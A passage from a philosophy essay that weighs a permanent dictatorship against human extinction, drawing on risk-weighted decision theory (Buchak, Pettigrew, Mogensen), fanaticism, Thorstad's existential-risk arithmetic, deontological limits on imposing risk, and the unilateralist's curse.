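The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applies Buchak's theory to human survival in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* (2022, published in *The Monist* in 2024). He imagines a donor choosing between a Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction, and a Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Either donation changes the probability of extinction this century by one in a hundred thousand. The table gives his four possible futures, with value measured in years of excellent human life.

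| Future | Value | Probability without a donation |
|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Middling | 10^11 | About 99% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1 in 100 |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million |

A gift to the Happy Future Fund adds about a billion excellent years in expected value. But with r(p) = p^1.5, which represents less risk aversion than squaring, the Quiet End Foundation ranks first, doing nothing second and the Happy Future Fund last. The function shrinks the weight on the long happy future to about 3.2 × 10^-8 and raises the weight on the long miserable one to about 1.5 × 10^-7. The miserable future gets nearly five times as much weight as the happy one, even though it is a hundred times less likely in this model.

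The result holds even if the probability of extinction changes greatly, for example by rising to one in six. It is less secure if the happy future contains art and science that are valuable in themselves. At an exponent of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund is the better choice once such goods make that future about two and a half times as valuable, but at 1.6 they would have to make it about eight times as valuable. Pettigrew does not advise anyone to redirect their donations. He expects many readers to treat the conclusion as refuting one of his premises, and he is undecided himself.

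The value assigned to the middling future deserves more scrutiny than it has received. In the version that lasts a billion years, that future contains 10^19 years of life, so a total value of 10^11 makes the average year worth a hundred-millionth of an excellent one. If the average year were worth a millionth instead, the total would be 10^13, and giving to the Happy Future Fund would be the better choice even for someone who squares probabilities. A dictatorship worth a hundredth of the good future would have a total of 10^17. Pettigrew's cautious donor therefore prefers extinction partly because almost every future between the very good and the very bad is worth practically nothing in the model. Someone who thinks a slightly better dystopia has substantial total value should not expect the same result.

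The answer also depends on which outcome counts as the catastrophe. In a 2019 lecture that Pettigrew describes, Buchak used the same theory to rank three ways to spend a fixed sum. She argued that averting extinction should come first, the health of people alive now second, and improving the chances of a wonderful long-term future third.

### Whose caution counts?

So far the argument applies only to people who are averse to risk. Pettigrew extends it to everyone with the example of eight roped climbers. The leader must decide, without consulting the others, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch. She knows that five would go on and three would turn back. They all care about the summit and about injury to the same degree, and differ only in their attitudes to risk. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, and infers that when a choice may harm other people, we should combine their attitudes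 to risk and give the cautious ones extra weight. Most people are fairly cautious, and future people probably will be too, so even a donor who is willing to take risks might have to choose as a cautious one would.

*Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* (Kowalczyk and Venkatesh 2024), a reply in the same issue of *The Monist*, explains the climbing example differently. Perhaps the leader should turn back because she has a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. That would also explain why a surgeon may perform a risky but beneficial operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even if the surgeon doesn't know how cautious the patient is.

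They add that our choices affect future people's attitudes to risk. Suppose a woman can have a child now or a different child later. The first would grow up timid and is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy. The second would grow up bold and is sure to be moderately satisfied. Whichever child she has, she should have had the other, because the timid child would favour the safe option and the bold child would favour the gamble. A choice about the dictator could have the same structure if his rule produced bold people and freedom produced timid ones.

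Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, finds a more basic difficulty in that two ways of combining people's attitudes to risk can give different results. We can add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply a cautious weighting to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Or we can work out how good the gamble is for each person, given her own attitude to risk, and then add up the results. Mogensen shows the difference with a lottery of a hundred tickets and two cautious people, Afryea and Beom-seok.

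| Policy | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $5m, Beom-seok $1m | Afryea $0, Beom-seok $1m |
| F | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $5m | Afryea $1m, Beom-seok $0 |

Afryea prefers F because it gives her a million for certain. Beom-seok prefers it too, because he will probably get nothing either way and F offers a much larger prize. Respecting their attitudes seems to require F. Yet whichever ticket comes up, the two policies produce the same pair of prizes and differ only in who gets which, so a utilitarian who cares about outcomes has no reason to prefer either. Respect for other people's caution therefore supports the second method, but that method fails when we choose for the distant future. A person who will exist only if humanity survives has no level of welfare if it goes extinct, so the gamble has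 no defined value for her. This is true of nearly all of the dictator's subjects.

### Is extinction the cautious choice?

Even a donor who is right to be cautious may be wrong to support the Quiet End Foundation. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh argue that she could work directly against possible causes of a miserable long future, such as permanent totalitarianism, war and factory farming. Whatever her attitude to risk, shifting a given amount of probability from the miserable future to a happy or middling one is better than shifting it to extinction. They also doubt that extinction could be brought about peacefully. Most people want children or sex, and the founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement concedes that his plan needs complete compliance and no accidents. The other methods are war, engineered disease or deliberate damage to the climate, and any of these could make the miserable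 future more likely.

This is a better reply to the practical proposal than to the ranking behind it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh allow that earlier extinction might be better than later extinction if those were the only options. In the asteroid case, extinction would happen without anyone starting a war, so a cautious chooser can refuse a regime with a 2% chance of hell by doing nothing.

She may, however, have misjudged how safe extinction is. Mogensen points out that Buchak's theory is sensitive to what happens elsewhere in the universe, even if we cannot affect it. Suppose the rest of the universe has one of n equally likely values, each at least 2 units away from the next. For someone who squares probabilities, refusing the dictator in the opening example then improves on extinction by

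0.1 − 0.495/n

With only one possible background value, this is −0.395, as before. With six, it is 0.0175, which is more than the 0.01 the regime offers, so she should refuse. She comes closer to being an ordinary expected-value maximiser as the background becomes more uncertain. Mogensen applies the same idea to Pettigrew's numbers. If there is a 20% chance that life elsewhere is worth 10^25, a 20% chance that it is worth −10^25 and a 60% chance that it is worth nothing, survival is better than extinction even for people who raise probabilities to the twenty-first power.

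This greatly weakens Pettigrew's argument, but the cautious person may reasonably find it strange. She has to refuse the dictator because she does not know the value of the distant universe, even though she would accept him if she learned it, whatever it turned out to be.

Risk aversion also changes the value of waiting. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two inhabited planets, with a 70% chance that both become utopias, worth 100 each, and a 30% chance that both become dystopias, worth −100 each. Someone who squares probabilities thinks this gamble is worse than extinction on either planet. Humanity can end itself now, or wait for an even chance of technology that could prevent the gamble on the other planet as well. Waiting might remove a risk she considers unacceptable, yet it has a risk-weighted value of −15.5, compared with −2 for ending humanity now, because the extra possibility of two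 empty planets takes more weight away from the utopia than from the dystopia. A person who wants extinction to avoid risk can therefore have less reason to keep her options open than one who wants it to prevent suffering.

### Very small chances of very large futures

Expected-value reasoning is more likely to seem reckless when the good future is enormous. If it is a billion times as valuable as the dictatorship, then d is one in a billion, and people should hold out for any greater chance of it. If humanity could spread through space, d might be as low as 10^-18, and people should hold out even if the engineers barely knew how to build a rocket.

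Philosophers call this fanaticism. A fanatical theory implies that, for any certain good and any probability above zero, that probability of a large enough prize is better than the certain good. Risk aversion raises the probability required for a given prize, but the theory remains fanatical. Squaring probabilities, for example, raises the break-even chance from one in a billion to about one in 32,000, but a larger good future would lower it again.

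Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024) that the alternatives are also hard to accept. In their example, a dying person trades tickets for extra years of life, but the same kind of trade can start from the dictatorship. Suppose we are certain to get the dictatorship, and someone offers to replace it with a 99.9% chance of a future ten times as good, with extinction otherwise. That seems a good trade. They then keep offering tenfold improvements, each of which reduces our remaining chance by a thousandth. After about 20,700 trades, we have a one-in-a-billion chance of something unimaginably good and will almost certainly go extinct.

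We can accept all the trades, which is reckless. We can refuse one of them, which means that at some point a tiny extra risk outweighs any gain, however large. Beckstead and Thomas call this timid. Or we can approve of each trade and still prefer the original dictatorship to the final gamble, which means giving up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

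Hayden Wilkinson accepts the first option in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He thinks that a slightly smaller chance of a sufficiently larger good is always an improvement, and that a long enough series of such improvements leads to fanaticism. He also argues that people who reject fanaticism let irrelevant facts decide what they should do. On some theories, their verdict on a gamble today may depend on how well life went in ancient Egypt. On others, they may have to choose one way while ignorant of ancient history, even though they know that any amount of research into it would lead them to choose the other way. Buchak's cautious chooser has much the same problem with facts about the distant universe.

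One problem for fanatics is that the dictator can use their reasoning too. Suppose d is one in a billion, and he points out that his regime has a one-in-ten-million chance of someday becoming the good future. That chance is worth a hundred times as much as everything else he offers. But adding a two-in-ten-million chance of a hell as bad as the good future is good would make his offer worse than extinction. The decision then depends on possibilities that nobody can estimate, and no longer on what life is like for his subjects.

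Gambles with no upper limit on value raise another problem. In one such gamble, a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the future is worth 2 if this happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite, although every result is finite. A fanatic who maximises expected value must prefer this gamble to any result it could produce, and would regret taking it whatever happened. Mogensen explains that when the standard axioms of expected utility theory are extended to gambles with infinitely many possible outcomes, they rule this out by requiring utility to have an upper and a lower limit.

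A limit on utility prevents fanaticism because no outcome can be more than a fixed number of times as good as the dictatorship. If the limit is a million times the dictatorship's value, nobody should give up the dictatorship for less than a one-in-a-million chance of anything. But a limit also leads to timidity. People whose future already had 99.9% of the greatest possible utility would refuse to make it a trillion times larger if that meant a 0.2% risk of extinction. Limits also make the choice depend on distant facts again. On the S-shaped curve that Mogensen considers, each further gain counts for less when the universe as a whole is good, but for more when it is bad enough. Someone who believed that suffering dominates the universe would therefore be risk-seeking about humanity's future.

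Ignoring any probability below some threshold, say one in 500,000, can go wrong when many small chances add up. Suppose a million independent teams of engineers each have a one-in-a-million chance of stopping the asteroid. Every team can ignore its own chance and go home, although together they have about a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. Assessing the whole programme at once solves this case, but then the answer depends on what we count as one programme. It can also depend on how finely we describe the outcomes. A one-in-100,000 chance of a good future is above the threshold, but if we divide that future into a hundred equally likely varieties, each falls below it and we would ignore them all.

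All of these positions are uncomfortable, but most versions of the dictator's offer do not require choosing between them. If d is 0.01 and the engineers have a 5% chance, the choice does not depend on a tiny probability. Fanaticism matters when d is minute because the good future fills a galaxy, and it is a reason not to let d alone settle the question.

### How long would freedom last?

Estimates of an enormous good future depend on the assumption that people would survive to enjoy it. David Thorstad, whose model of extinction risk gave every century the same value and the same danger, thinks that advocates of reducing existential risk often assume this without noticing. According to Vanderbilt University's *Vanderbilt philosopher says optimism about existential risk is central to reducing it* (2023), published estimates of existential risk this century include one in six and nearly one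 in five. Risks that high make prevention sound urgent, but if the danger stayed at one in six per century, humanity could expect only five more centuries.

Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* shows that making this century completely safe is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, if later centuries remain as dangerous as before. At a risk of 20% a century, it raises the value of the future from four centuries to five. At a risk of 1%, it raises that value from 99 centuries to 100. Removing a higher risk is not worth more because the people spared soon face the same risk again. To justify claims that prevention has astronomical value, pessimists about the present need to show that the risk will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

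Thorstad develops the criticism in *Three Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* (2024), where he objects to calculations that treat the risk over all of history as one quantity that somebody could reduce slightly today. Bostrom's reduction of a millionth of one percentage point is larger than it sounds, because for humanity to have even that much chance of surviving a billion years, the average risk per century has to be below about two in a million. Thorstad also objects to ignoring the other dangers people would face after escaping one, and to assuming that the population will stay as large as the planet allows.

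For the dictator's offer, this arithmetic can change d greatly. Suppose a free century is worth 100 and a century under him is worth 1, but he eliminates every risk of extinction and his regime lasts ten thousand centuries, so it is worth 10,000 in total. If free people face no risk either, their future is worth a million over the same period, and d is 0.01. If they face a 0.1% risk of extinction each century, d is about 0.1. At 1%, the two futures are worth almost the same. At 20%, the free future is worth only 400, so the regime is 25 times as good, and a totalist should accept it even if the engineers are certain to succeed.

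This isn't enough for the dictator to win the argument. If his regime faced the same risk in every century as a free society, d would be 0.01 however high that risk was. A single ruler might prevent wars between states but still blunder into a disaster that rival governments would have avoided. Free people might also find ways to become safe, making the high risk temporary. The population assumption is uncertain too. If free people had so few children that their numbers fell to a tenth of his subjects', d would rise from 0.01 to 0.1. If his subjects stopped having children instead, d would fall.

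### Acting without knowing the numbers

Most of our acts have consequences that nobody can foresee. Helping a stranger across the road slightly changes when the stranger gets home. That may affect which children are born, and one of them could become a tyrant. In *Cluelessness* (2016), Hilary Greaves argues that this kind of ignorance need not trouble us. We have no more reason to expect a tyrant if we help than if we don't, so the possibilities cancel out.

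The choice is harder when we have real reasons to expect large effects in both directions but no idea how to weigh them. Refusing the dictator might encourage later generations to defend their freedom, or it might start a war that produces a worse ruler. If we accept him, that might end an age of dangerous rivalry or remove the people who would have spotted the next danger. We cannot assume that these effects cancel out just because we do not know how large they are.

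The table shows how the expected gain from settling, d − p, changes with d and p. A positive number favours the dictator. The lowest d describes a regime slightly worse than extinction, d = 0.01 is the standard example, and the higher values reflect doubts about how good a free future would be or how long it would last.

| Value of the regime (d) | Good future has a 0.5% chance | 5% chance | 20% chance |
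|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | −0.015 | −0.06 | −0.21 |
| 0.01 | +0.005 | −0.04 | −0.19 |
| 0.1 | +0.095 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.5 | +0.495 | +0.45 | +0.30 |

Reasonable people could defend any of these rows, and in a crisis they might also disagree about the columns. At a 5% chance, they should hold out if d is 0.01 but settle if it is 0.1. If d is 0.01 but the chance is 0.5% rather than 5%, they should settle.

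Mogensen describes a common proposal that people who are unsure which theory of value is right should weight each theory's verdict by their confidence in it. Someone who divides her confidence equally between total utilitarianism and a critical-level theory with a level of 2 should then act mostly as if the critical level were 1. The dictator's subjects have a lifetime welfare of exactly 1, so their entire civilisation adds no value, and d is zero. If her confidence in total utilitarianism is 60%, the level is 0.8, and the regime is again better than extinction. Mogensen notes that this kind of averaging tends to favour pessimism. Philosophers defend critical levels of zero and above, but hardly anyone directly defends a negative one, so averaging usually raises the welfare a life needs in order to add value.

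Averaging still requires definite degrees of confidence, which a clueless person lacks. Another approach treats her estimates like the critical range, so that one act is better only if it is better on every estimate. If her estimates cover the whole table, neither settling nor holding out is better. She could instead choose the act whose worst estimate is higher. Here that is holding out, with a worst estimate of 0.005 compared with −0.01 for settling. But if she dropped the row with a negative d, the same rule would favour settling.

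Defenders of expected value reply that people's choices imply estimates even when they refuse to make them. Someone who accepts the dictator when the engineers have a 5% chance is acting as if the dictator's regime were worth more than a twentieth of the good future. If she cannot believe that, she has a reason to reconsider, which she would have missed without doing the calculation. Kavka's attempt to compare disasters without figures ran into a similar difficulty.

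The reply is sound for someone who accepts expected value and claims to prefer one of the options. It does not show that everyone has precise estimates in mind. A person who tosses a coin because she cannot compare the options need not believe that d equals p, and a cautious person who settles at 5% commits herself only to a d above 0.0025. Each can still ask what value of d her choice would require. An alliance that does not know whether the regime is worth 1% or 4% of the good future can still agree to hold out for a 5% chance if its members maximise expected value. If its estimates run from 1% to 10%, its members need to learn more about the dictator or the engineers, because better arithmetic will not tell them which option to choose.

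## May anyone impose a bad future to avert a worse one?

Suppose the engineers have only a 0.5% chance of stopping the asteroid, and the dictatorship is worth a hundredth as much as the good future. Accepting the dictator's offer then has twice the expected value of refusing it. Suppose also that one government can accept for everyone by putting its army under his command. Most of the people he would rule have not agreed to this, and nearly all have not been born yet. Someone could agree with all of these numbers and still think it would be wrong for the government to accept.

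### Risks that nobody agreed to

In 1982 Lackey condemned nuclear deterrence by counting expected deaths. Three years later he argued that it was wrong regardless of the death toll, because of the people it put at risk. By his count, two thirds of the world's population lived outside the five countries that practised deterrence, under the threat of a nuclear winter caused by weapons they did not control. He cites the legal scholar George Fletcher, who held that imposing a risk on people is fair only if they can impose a similar risk in return. Drivers endanger one another about equally, but a country without nuclear weapons cannot endanger a superpower, and Lackey notes that the nuclear powers were making every effort to keep it that way. He also rejects the idea that the United States had earned some credit by never starting a preventive war, comparing this to giving drivers credit for staying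 sober.

A permanent dictatorship does badly on Fletcher's test because its subjects could not threaten their ruler, and people born a thousand years later could do nothing to the government that accepted his offer. But refusing the offer also exposes people to a danger they have not agreed to, so a theory that forbade every risk without consent would forbid both choices. If the government refused, ten billion people would face a 99.5% chance of death, and many of them might prefer the dictator.

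Deontologists, who think that some acts are wrong even when they would have the best results, usually avoid this problem by distinguishing killing from failing to save. Lackey considers that distinction essential to their view. A government that refuses the offer fails to save people from an asteroid it did not send, while one that accepts helps to subjugate them. But the distinction does not always favour resisting the dictator. If the only way to stop him were a revolt that might start a nuclear war, the rebels would be imposing a risk of extinction.

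Kavka discusses a stricter requirement, proposed by the philosopher Gerald Dworkin, that people who impose a risk must be able to show those they endanger that they benefit from the policy on the whole. Kavka objects that this would rule out quarantines, because some contagious people would be better off going free. It might also rule out private cars, which endanger people who never drive. He would allow a practice if its benefits to some groups sufficiently outweighed the losses to others. This seems right about quarantines, but people confined in a quarantine are eventually released and can vote against whoever ordered it, which the dictator's subjects could never do.

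Appeals to individual consent also leave out most of what a totalist cares about. Lackey imagines a sadistic dictator who makes a hundred prisoners choose between having one of them, picked by lot, executed and taking a 1% chance that all of them are. Each prisoner has a 1% chance of dying either way, and so has little self-interested reason to prefer one lottery to the other. If the prisoners were the whole human race, the first lottery would kill 1% of people and the second would carry a 1% risk of extinction. On Parfit's reasoning, the first would be much better, although no individual is safer under it.

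### Doing the lesser evil oneself

Even if accepting a bad outcome is sometimes right, people may object to bringing it about themselves. Williams gives the best-known example in *Against Utilitarianism*. Jim arrives in a small South American town where soldiers have tied twenty people to a wall. The captain says he picked them at random and is about to have them shot to discourage protests against the government. He offers to let Jim, as a foreign guest, kill one of them. If Jim does, the captain will release the other nineteen. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty.

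A utilitarian will say that Jim should shoot. Williams objects less to this answer than to utilitarians finding it obvious. They compare one death with twenty and treat it as a minor detail that Jim would kill the one and Pedro the twenty. In passages quoted in a handout from MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics*, Williams stresses the difference between a person's own projects and other people's. He thinks it absurd to expect a man to abandon what he most deeply cares about "when the sums come in from the utility network", because other people's plans have partly determined those sums.

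The handout asks whether this difference can matter as much as Williams suggests. A person deciding whether to send money for famine relief has much the same reason to give whether drought or corrupt officials caused the famine. In reply to Williams, *Utilitarianism and Obviousness* (2004) argues that a utilitarian can easily explain why it isn't obvious that Jim should shoot, since it isn't obvious that utilitarianism is true. This is a fair answer to the charge of overconfidence, but it does not address Jim's reluctance to kill. A utilitarian surgeon who was certain of her theory might still think something was wrong with a colleague who could shoot a stranger without hesitating.

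Accepting Jim's offer is easier to justify than accepting the dictator's, for two reasons. The first is that the captives would agree to it. Futility Closet's *A Good Deed* (2011) reproduces the passage, in which they are "obviously begging him to accept". The man Jim shoots would have died anyway, so shooting him leaves him no worse off, and he may have preferred a one-in-twenty chance of dying to the certainty of it. The second is that the offer saves nearly everyone. If the deaths of all twenty count as 0 and the release of all twenty as 1, shooting one captive secures 0.95. Jim wonders whether he could seize a gun and hold off the soldiers, but even if that plan had a 90% chance of saving everyone, shooting one captive would save more lives in expectation. The dictator offers only 0.01 on the same scale, so people have reason to try a plan that will very probably fail.

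Pedro could also put down his rifle. In *What Pedro could do*, Woodard (2007) contrasts the criticism that utilitarians neglect the importance of what Jim does with the criticism that they neglect what Pedro could do. The second criticism applies well to the man with the rockets, who could save everyone and ask for nothing. A utilitarian will answer that he won't, and that people have to choose given what he will do. But his power to do better affects who is to blame and gives people a reason to put pressure on him before they treat his terms as fixed.

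### How much has to be at stake?

Few philosophers think that rights hold whatever the consequences. Kavka names Robert Nozick, Thomas Nagel, Richard Brandt and Michael Walzer among those who describe certain acts as absolutely forbidden but concede that preventing a catastrophe might require exceptions. The general position is now called threshold deontology. On this view, violating someone's rights for a modest gain is wrong, but it is permissible when enough is at stake.

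McMahan (1985) thinks it wrong, other things being equal, to support a policy that risks terrible wrongs being done in one's name, and in *Deterrence and Deontology* he suggests this as an objection to nuclear weapons. Citizens who voted to give a dictator permanent power would run this risk, because they would be authorising whatever he did with it. But McMahan allows that a country may run such a risk if the alternative would be "very much worse".

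A related idea is lesser-evil justification, on which someone may infringe a person's right if that is the only way to prevent a much greater harm, although the right still counts and she may owe the victim compensation. Kavka describes somebody in a room with dynamite that is about to explode. He thinks she may throw it out of the window, even though it could injure passers-by, while a heroic person might stay and face the blast. If her family is in the room, the heroic choice is less clearly the better one. People who accepted the dictator would likewise save themselves and leave their descendants to live with the result. But the passers-by would have been safe if she had done nothing, whereas the descendants would never have existed. If extinction is the only alternative and every life under the dictator is worth living, accepting him is fairly easy to justify as a lesser evil, because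 it infringes people's right to govern themselves without making anyone worse off than they would otherwise have been.

The justification becomes much weaker if a free future is still possible, because the government may then be taking away something people would have had. Suppose a threshold deontologist requires the expected gain to be at least ten times the expected loss. Accepting the offer gains d if the engineers would have failed, and loses 1 − d if they would have succeeded. With p as their chance of success, she accepts only if

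(1 − p) × d ≥ 10 × p × (1 − d)

If d is 0.01, the threshold deontologist accepts only when p is about 0.1% or lower, whereas a utilitarian accepts whenever p is below 1%. In the opening example p is 0.5%, which makes the expected gain only about twice the expected loss, so the utilitarian accepts and the threshold deontologist refuses. A marginal improvement over extinction can therefore meet the threshold, but only when there is almost no chance of a better future.

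Nobody has a principled reason for choosing ten rather than five or fifty, a standard complaint about threshold deontology. How one measures the stakes matters even more. If the threshold is a fixed amount of good, almost any reduction in extinction risk exceeds it. On a totalist count, even a one-in-a-million chance of replacing extinction with the dictatorship is worth 10^8 units of welfare, as much as a million excellent lives. A fixed threshold could therefore forbid demolishing people's houses to build a road, yet permit ruling them forever to slightly reduce the risk of extinction.

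Kavka assumes that utilitarian considerations prevail when a great deal is at stake, such as life or death for a very large number of people. He realises that many readers would reject this, so he limits it to cases that meet three conditions. The act must prevent something bad rather than produce extra benefits, people must be likely to suffer serious injustice without it, and it must carry at most a small risk that the agent will do something inherently evil.

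The dictator's offer does not fit these conditions well. Most of its value lies in 10^14 future lives, which are an extra benefit, so only the deaths of people now alive clearly count. An asteroid is not an injustice, though a war of extermination would be. The third condition causes the most difficulty, because a country that threatens nuclear retaliation will probably never have to carry it out, while a government that accepts the dictator makes his rule certain. A person who surrenders only for herself does nothing evil, but this government would be forcing everyone else to surrender too. Kavka's defence of deterrence therefore offers little support for imposing a permanent tyranny.

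### Giving in to threats

Utilitarians can reject all of these claims about rights and still have good reasons not to accept every future that is slightly better than extinction. One reason is that other people would find out, and someone who is known to give in will face more demands, as in Russell's game of Chicken.

Suppose the dictator has no rockets but has built a weapon that could kill everyone, and will use it unless people submit. Let a be the chance that somebody makes a threat like this if people are known to submit, b the chance if they are known to refuse, and c the chance that he carries out a threat they refuse. If people otherwise reach the good future, then

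value of a policy of submitting = 1 − a(1 − d)

value of a policy of refusing = 1 − bc

The table gives both values when a is 20% and c is 50%.

| Value of the dictatorship (d) | Submit | Refuse, if this deters nobody (b = 20%) | Refuse, if this deters nine in ten (b = 2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.802 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

When d is 0.01, refusing is better even without any deterrence, because submitting loses nearly everything and the threat might be a bluff. Deterrence changes the answer only when the dictatorship is fairly good. The deterrence argument applies more strongly to threats than to the original offer, because refusing the man with the rockets does not make asteroids less likely, although it might discourage others from buying up the means of rescue.

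A policy of refusing works only if people believe it. Kavka notes that a small country may deter an invasion if it is disposed to resist even when resistance would be suicidal. But he argues that a rational and morally good person cannot sincerely intend to do something she knows she would have conclusive reasons not to do. If refusing would kill everyone, she will see when the time comes that she should submit, and the dictator can predict this.

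A constitution could take the decision away from her by giving no official the authority to transfer permanent power, and armies could have standing orders to ignore anyone who tried. This would make refusal more credible but would also remove the chance to give in to a dictator who was not bluffing. For a utilitarian, whether the arrangement is worthwhile depends on how many threats it prevents and how often it fails.

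### Emergencies as excuses

People have often defended terrible acts by claiming that the alternative was worse. McMahan discusses the claim that the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki saved lives, because an invasion of Japan might have killed half a million people. He answers that an invasion was necessary only because the United States insisted on unconditional surrender. If he is right, the defence depends on ignoring the option of a negotiated peace. A dictator who presents himself as the only alternative to extinction ignores other options in the same way.

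Moral scruples may not stop governments from acting on such arguments, either. Lackey reports that the United States considered preventive war against the Soviet Union in 1948 and 1954, and against China in 1964. He says it decided against war mainly for military reasons.

In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, Crary argues that philosophers who prioritize preventing extinction are supplying a new excuse of this kind. If a tiny reduction in the risk is an enormous moral achievement, she writes, it "would justify almost any means", including steps that led to millions of deaths. She accepts that not all of these philosophers contemplate violence and that some oppose it, but thinks they offer far too little to distinguish their calculations from those of murderous dictators.

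The danger is real, but a theory is not false because people could misuse it. Crary's description also fits a simple concern with survival better than it fits expected value reasoning, which counts the good future that a permanent tyranny would prevent as a loss. But people facing an emergency may not calculate carefully, and those most eager for power have the strongest motive to get the answer wrong. A utilitarian has to take these mistakes into account.

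### Ten governments that could act alone

Mistakes can be likely even if nobody wants power. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider groups in which each member can take some drastic step without the others. Everybody wants what is best for all, but they disagree about whether the step would help. If it would in fact do harm, it is enough for one member to think otherwise. With N members, each with an independent chance p of making this mistake, the chance that somebody goes ahead is

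1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose ten governments could each put the dictator in power, and each independently has a 10% chance of wrongly judging that it should. The chance that at least one makes this mistake is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. To bring that down to 10%, each government's chance of error would have to be about 1%.

Bostrom and colleagues compare the situation to an auction, in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. Their example is Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a few rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

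They propose a principle of conformity, on which people in this position should make themselves less likely to act alone. They could discuss the evidence with each other, or require a more favourable estimate before acting. In one of their models, in which true values and errors both have a standard deviation of 1, a person who is the only one able to act should go ahead whenever her estimate is above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should wait for an estimate above 1. A third method is to let the group decide. If at least six of the ten governments had to agree, the chance of wrongly installing the dictator would fall from 65% to about 0.015%. As with the voting AI systems, that figure depends on the errors being independent.

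Requiring everyone to agree can be just as dangerous as letting anyone act. If the rival rockets needed the help of all ten governments, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, there would be a 65% chance that at least one would block the plan. Bostrom and colleagues count such vetoes as part of the same problem. They also leave open who should have a vote. Perhaps everyone the decision affects should have one, but in the dictator's case nearly all of those people do not yet exist.

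Bostrom and colleagues admit that history does not clearly support their principle, because much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. For example, Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most people with access to them presumably thought he should not. A forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, cites this admission against the principle. One answer is that people remember successful rebels better than unsuccessful ones. Another is that earlier societies may have been so deferential that a bias towards acting alone was a useful correction. A third is that others can argue with or prosecute a leaker who makes a mistake, whereas nobody could correct a government that had wrongly installed a permanent dictator.

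### Firm rules

These dangers suggest that a utilitarian should sometimes follow a rule instead of calculating. The philosopher R. M. Hare developed this idea into two-level utilitarianism. At the intuitive level, people follow simple principles, such as keeping promises and not killing, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they use utilitarian reasoning to decide which principles to teach and what to do when principles conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with complete knowledge and no bias, who could always think at the critical level. People lack time and information and easily persuade themselves that what they want is right, so they usually do better by following principles.

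A rule against seizing permanent power, or helping anyone else seize it, is easy to defend in this way. Suppose that extinction really is the only alternative to a dictatorship in 1% of apparent emergencies, and that a leader judges correctly 90% of the time. In 10,000 apparent emergencies, she would correctly install a dictator 90 times and wrongly install one 990 times. If d, the dictatorship's value as a fraction of the good future's, is 0.01, the correct decisions gain 90 × 0.01, or 0.9. If humanity would have reached the good future in the other cases, the mistakes lose 990 × 0.99, or about 980. She would do far better by always following the rule, even though her judgement is quite good.

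Critics of two-level utilitarianism argue that its rules fail when people most need them. A utilitarian values a rule only for its results, so if she becomes convinced that breaking it would save the world, she has every reason to break it. That reason appears to grow stronger as the stakes rise.

This charge is partly mistaken about the choice between dystopia and extinction. Higher stakes increase the harm of a mistake as much as the value of a correct decision, so how confident she must be still depends on d. If d is 0.01, she should break the rule only if she is more than 99% sure that the good future is out of reach, and that confidence is justified. If d were 0.5, the threshold would be 50%. The utilitarian case for a firm rule is therefore strongest when the dystopia is only slightly better than extinction.

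The critics are right in principle, though. If astronomers in every country confirmed that the asteroid would hit and there were no engineers, a utilitarian thinking critically would accept the dictator. Rule consequentialists try to avoid this by holding that the best rules determine which acts are right, so an act can be wrong even when it would do more good. Bostrom and colleagues think these rules would plausibly include one against acting alone. But the best rules would hardly require everyone to die, so they would probably contain an exception for disasters, and people would argue about when it applied. The most a utilitarian can do is make the exception difficult to use, for example by requiring independent groups to confirm both the danger and the lack of alternatives.

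### Policies that citizens could accept

A government that wants to prevent extinction can also avoid most of these conflicts by choosing measures its citizens would support. Shulman and Thornley recommend this to people who care mainly about the distant future in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* If the loss of future generations outweighs nearly everything else, it could justify very heavy burdens on people alive now. A government might cut pensions and medical care to pay for underground colonies whose residents never left. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that no democratic government could adopt and maintain it, because voters would not tolerate it for long.

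Shulman and Thornley instead propose ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which American agencies already use for road safety and pollution. The measures they consider include prototype vaccines, safer laboratories and wastewater monitoring for new pathogens. They estimate that these would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years and reduce the risk of a catastrophe that killed at least five billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points. Each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million a life, the lowest figure in the Department of Transportation's range, that is worth $1.27 trillion. They reduce this to $646 billion because the benefits come later, but it is still well above the cost.

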